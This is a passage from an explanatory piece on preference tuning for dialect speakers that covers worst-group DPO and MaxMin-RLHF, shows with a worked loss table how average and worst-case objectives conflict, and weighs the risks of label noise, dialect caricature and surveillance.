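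Recognising a user's variety of English could sometimes prevent a mistake. A British user who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear, while an American wants trousers. But in the tests, models chose from a list rather than writing replies or carrying out requests. The main results also include no check for lost general ability, so the alignment tax of this remedy is unknown.

### Training for the worst-off group

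General remedies for the alignment tax don't necessarily protect dialect speakers. Kim and colleagues' data selection method tries to maximise the gain in alignment minus the loss in average benchmark score. If all the benchmarks are in standard English, a loss in AAE performance doesn't affect that difference.

Its filter removes pairs in which the starting model already strongly favors one reply, which could even put dialect at a disadvantage. Models usually assign AAE replies a lower probability than standard ones, so the filter would probably remove many pairs in which the AAE reply is the preferred one. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Pairs with an AAE question and two standard replies should be less affected.

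Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, change the goal of training instead. They abbreviate their method as GRPO too, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method above. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all preference pairs. Their version minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

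$D_g$ holds the preference pairs from group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are at least zero and add up to one. The two forms are equal because the weighted average loss is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. In practice, training alternates between raising the weight of groups whose losses have been high and updating the model with those weights.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose every user sends the same request, 90% prefer a long reply and 10% a short one, and the model can't tell the users apart. Let $p$ be the probability that the DPO formula assigns to the long reply winning. The loss is $-\log p$ for the majority and $-\log(1-p)$ for the minority.

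| Choice of $p$ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (best average) | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| 0.7 (a compromise) | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 (best worst case) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average loss is lowest when $p$ equals the majority's share of users. The larger of the two groups' losses is lowest when they are equal. That gives the minority half the weight, five times its share of users, and raises the majority's loss more than sixfold. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they also explore an objective between the two extremes.

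Much of this conflict disappears if the prompt identifies which group is asking, because the model can then give each group the reply that group prefers. The method therefore adds a group label to the prompt. A request in dialect often already indicates the group.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the same principle with separate reward models. They first prove that a single reward model can't fit groups with different tastes. In their setting, the distance between the shared reward parameters $\phi^*$ and those that suit group $u$ is at least

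$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, $\eta_u$ is its share of the feedback, and $D$ limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks, though a group with 1% of the feedback is already close to the limit.

MaxMin-RLHF uses film reviews to show how tuning with a single reward can neglect a minority's preferences. Most of the judges cared about positive sentiment, and a minority cared about brevity. A model tuned with one reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. The paper's method learns a reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise whichever group's reward is lowest.

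This account doesn't fully fit dialect. SAE and AAE speakers who ask the same mathematics question want the same correct answer, so a single reward model could serve both if it handled both varieties equally well. The worst-group goal could still help by giving more weight to questions that are harder for the model. But it would also give more weight to questions that are judged inconsistently, because both difficulty and noise raise the loss. If judges choose the better answer only 73% of the time, the loss can't fall below about 0.58, compared with 0.33 at 90%. A group with inconsistent judges could therefore keep most of the weight even after the model had learned all it could from that group's data.

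Giving a small group more weight also magnifies errors in its labels. Suppose AAE supplied 0.81% of the pairs, about the share of prompts with detectable dialect in OLMo's preference data, and received half the total weight. In the procedure of Ramesh and colleagues, each AAE pair would then move the model over 100 times as far as an equally informative SAE pair. A few wrong labels could do real damage, so the method would need more AAE data as well as more weight on it.

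Neither paper tests its method on varieties of English. Ramesh and colleagues report gains for the worst-off groups on data about global opinions, and Chakraborty and colleagues report improvements over existing methods with GPT-2 and Tülu 2. The three 2026 dialect projects described above used ordinary SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning and did not optimize for the worst-off group.

### Labels, caricature and surveillance

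One objection to worst-group training is that someone has to label each person's group. Chakraborty and colleagues instead infer the groups from people's choices, alternating between estimating who belongs together and refitting each group's reward model. But people with similar preferences may not share a dialect. If AAE speakers wanted the same answers as everyone else but the model misread their questions, the procedure would not separate them from other people.

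A better approach for dialect, which already works for benchmarks, is to pay dialect speakers to write the prompts and to label texts rather than people. The developer, who can best afford it, then bears the cost.

The worry about caricature is well supported, at least when models are trained to write dialect. Rules can produce combinations that no speaker would use, and training can reward them. Calibrated pairs and the linguists' ratings both reduce the risk, but developers would still need to ask speakers whether they like the result. Developers could also put dialect only in the questions and keep the answers standard. Bad synthetic questions would still waste training, but they wouldn't teach a chatbot to caricature its users' dialect. Painter and colleagues mention earlier methods of this general kind, TADA and HyperLoRA, which add small trainable components to help models handle dialect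 input.

The risk of surveillance is harder to dismiss. Painter and colleagues warn that others could use dialect-sensitive models to infer where someone comes from or which demographic group they belong to. A developer could make a model better at this without meaning to. When Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to choose suitable replies, its accuracy at identifying the variety used in one-turn conversations rose by 16 to 19.5 points.

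Refusing to improve service for dialect speakers would do little to prevent this, and those speakers would keep getting worse answers. The best models in that study already identified the variety correctly about 70% of the time without special training, and anyone determined to sort messages by dialect could train a classifier to do it.

The objection is stronger against products that guess a user's variety and store the guess. A separate model for each variety needs such a guess unless users say which one they want. Restating a question or training on labelled questions doesn't require one. A setting would let users choose the variety used in replies without the company having to infer anything about them.
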